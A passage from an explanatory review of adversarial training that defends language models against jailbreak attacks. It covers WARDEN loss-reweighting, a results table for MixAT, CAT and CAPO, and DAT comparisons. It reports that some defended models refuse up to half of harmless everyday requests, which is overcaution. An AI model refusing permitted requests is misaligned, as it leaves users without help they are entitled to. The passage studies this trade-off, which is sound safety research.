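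Changing the weights of training examples can also make a model refuse more. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, propose WARDEN, which leaves the attack unchanged and gives more weight to requests with a high loss after the attack. In simplified form, request $i$ has the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}$$

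where $\ell_i$ is its loss, and a smaller $\tau$ concentrates training on the worst cases. The formula resembles the smooth version of BETA, but it weights different requests instead of different attacks on the same one.

The table shows WARDEN's effect on three existing methods. CAPO is a version of CAT that needs no harmless training examples. Attack success is an average over four tests, and the last two columns use the 40 everyday requests.

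| Model and method | Attack success before | After | Harmless answered before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | 3.1 | 1.3 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 65.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6 | 12.1 | 97.5 | 47.5 |

WARDEN made all three models more robust without adding an attack, so a mixture's gain over a simple average could partly reflect better weighting. But two of the models also began to refuse many harmless requests. For CAT on Llama-3-8B, the table shows a version of WARDEN that learns $\tau$ during training. A version that recalculates $\tau$ at every step lowered attack success less, to 4.5%, but the model still answered every harmless request. Some of the larger gain in the table may therefore come from the model refusing more requests in general.

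Comparing defences at the same rate of harmless answers avoids this problem. Hu and colleagues did this by training models with different settings, and DAT was more robust to Inpainting than CAT and MixAT across the range. They also compared two DAT models matched this way, one trained on the sixteen most effective generated requests for each behaviour and the other on the sixteen least effective. The first withstood Inpainting on 78% of the behaviours and the second on 39%, so the difference came from the quality of the training attacks, not from a greater tendency to refuse.
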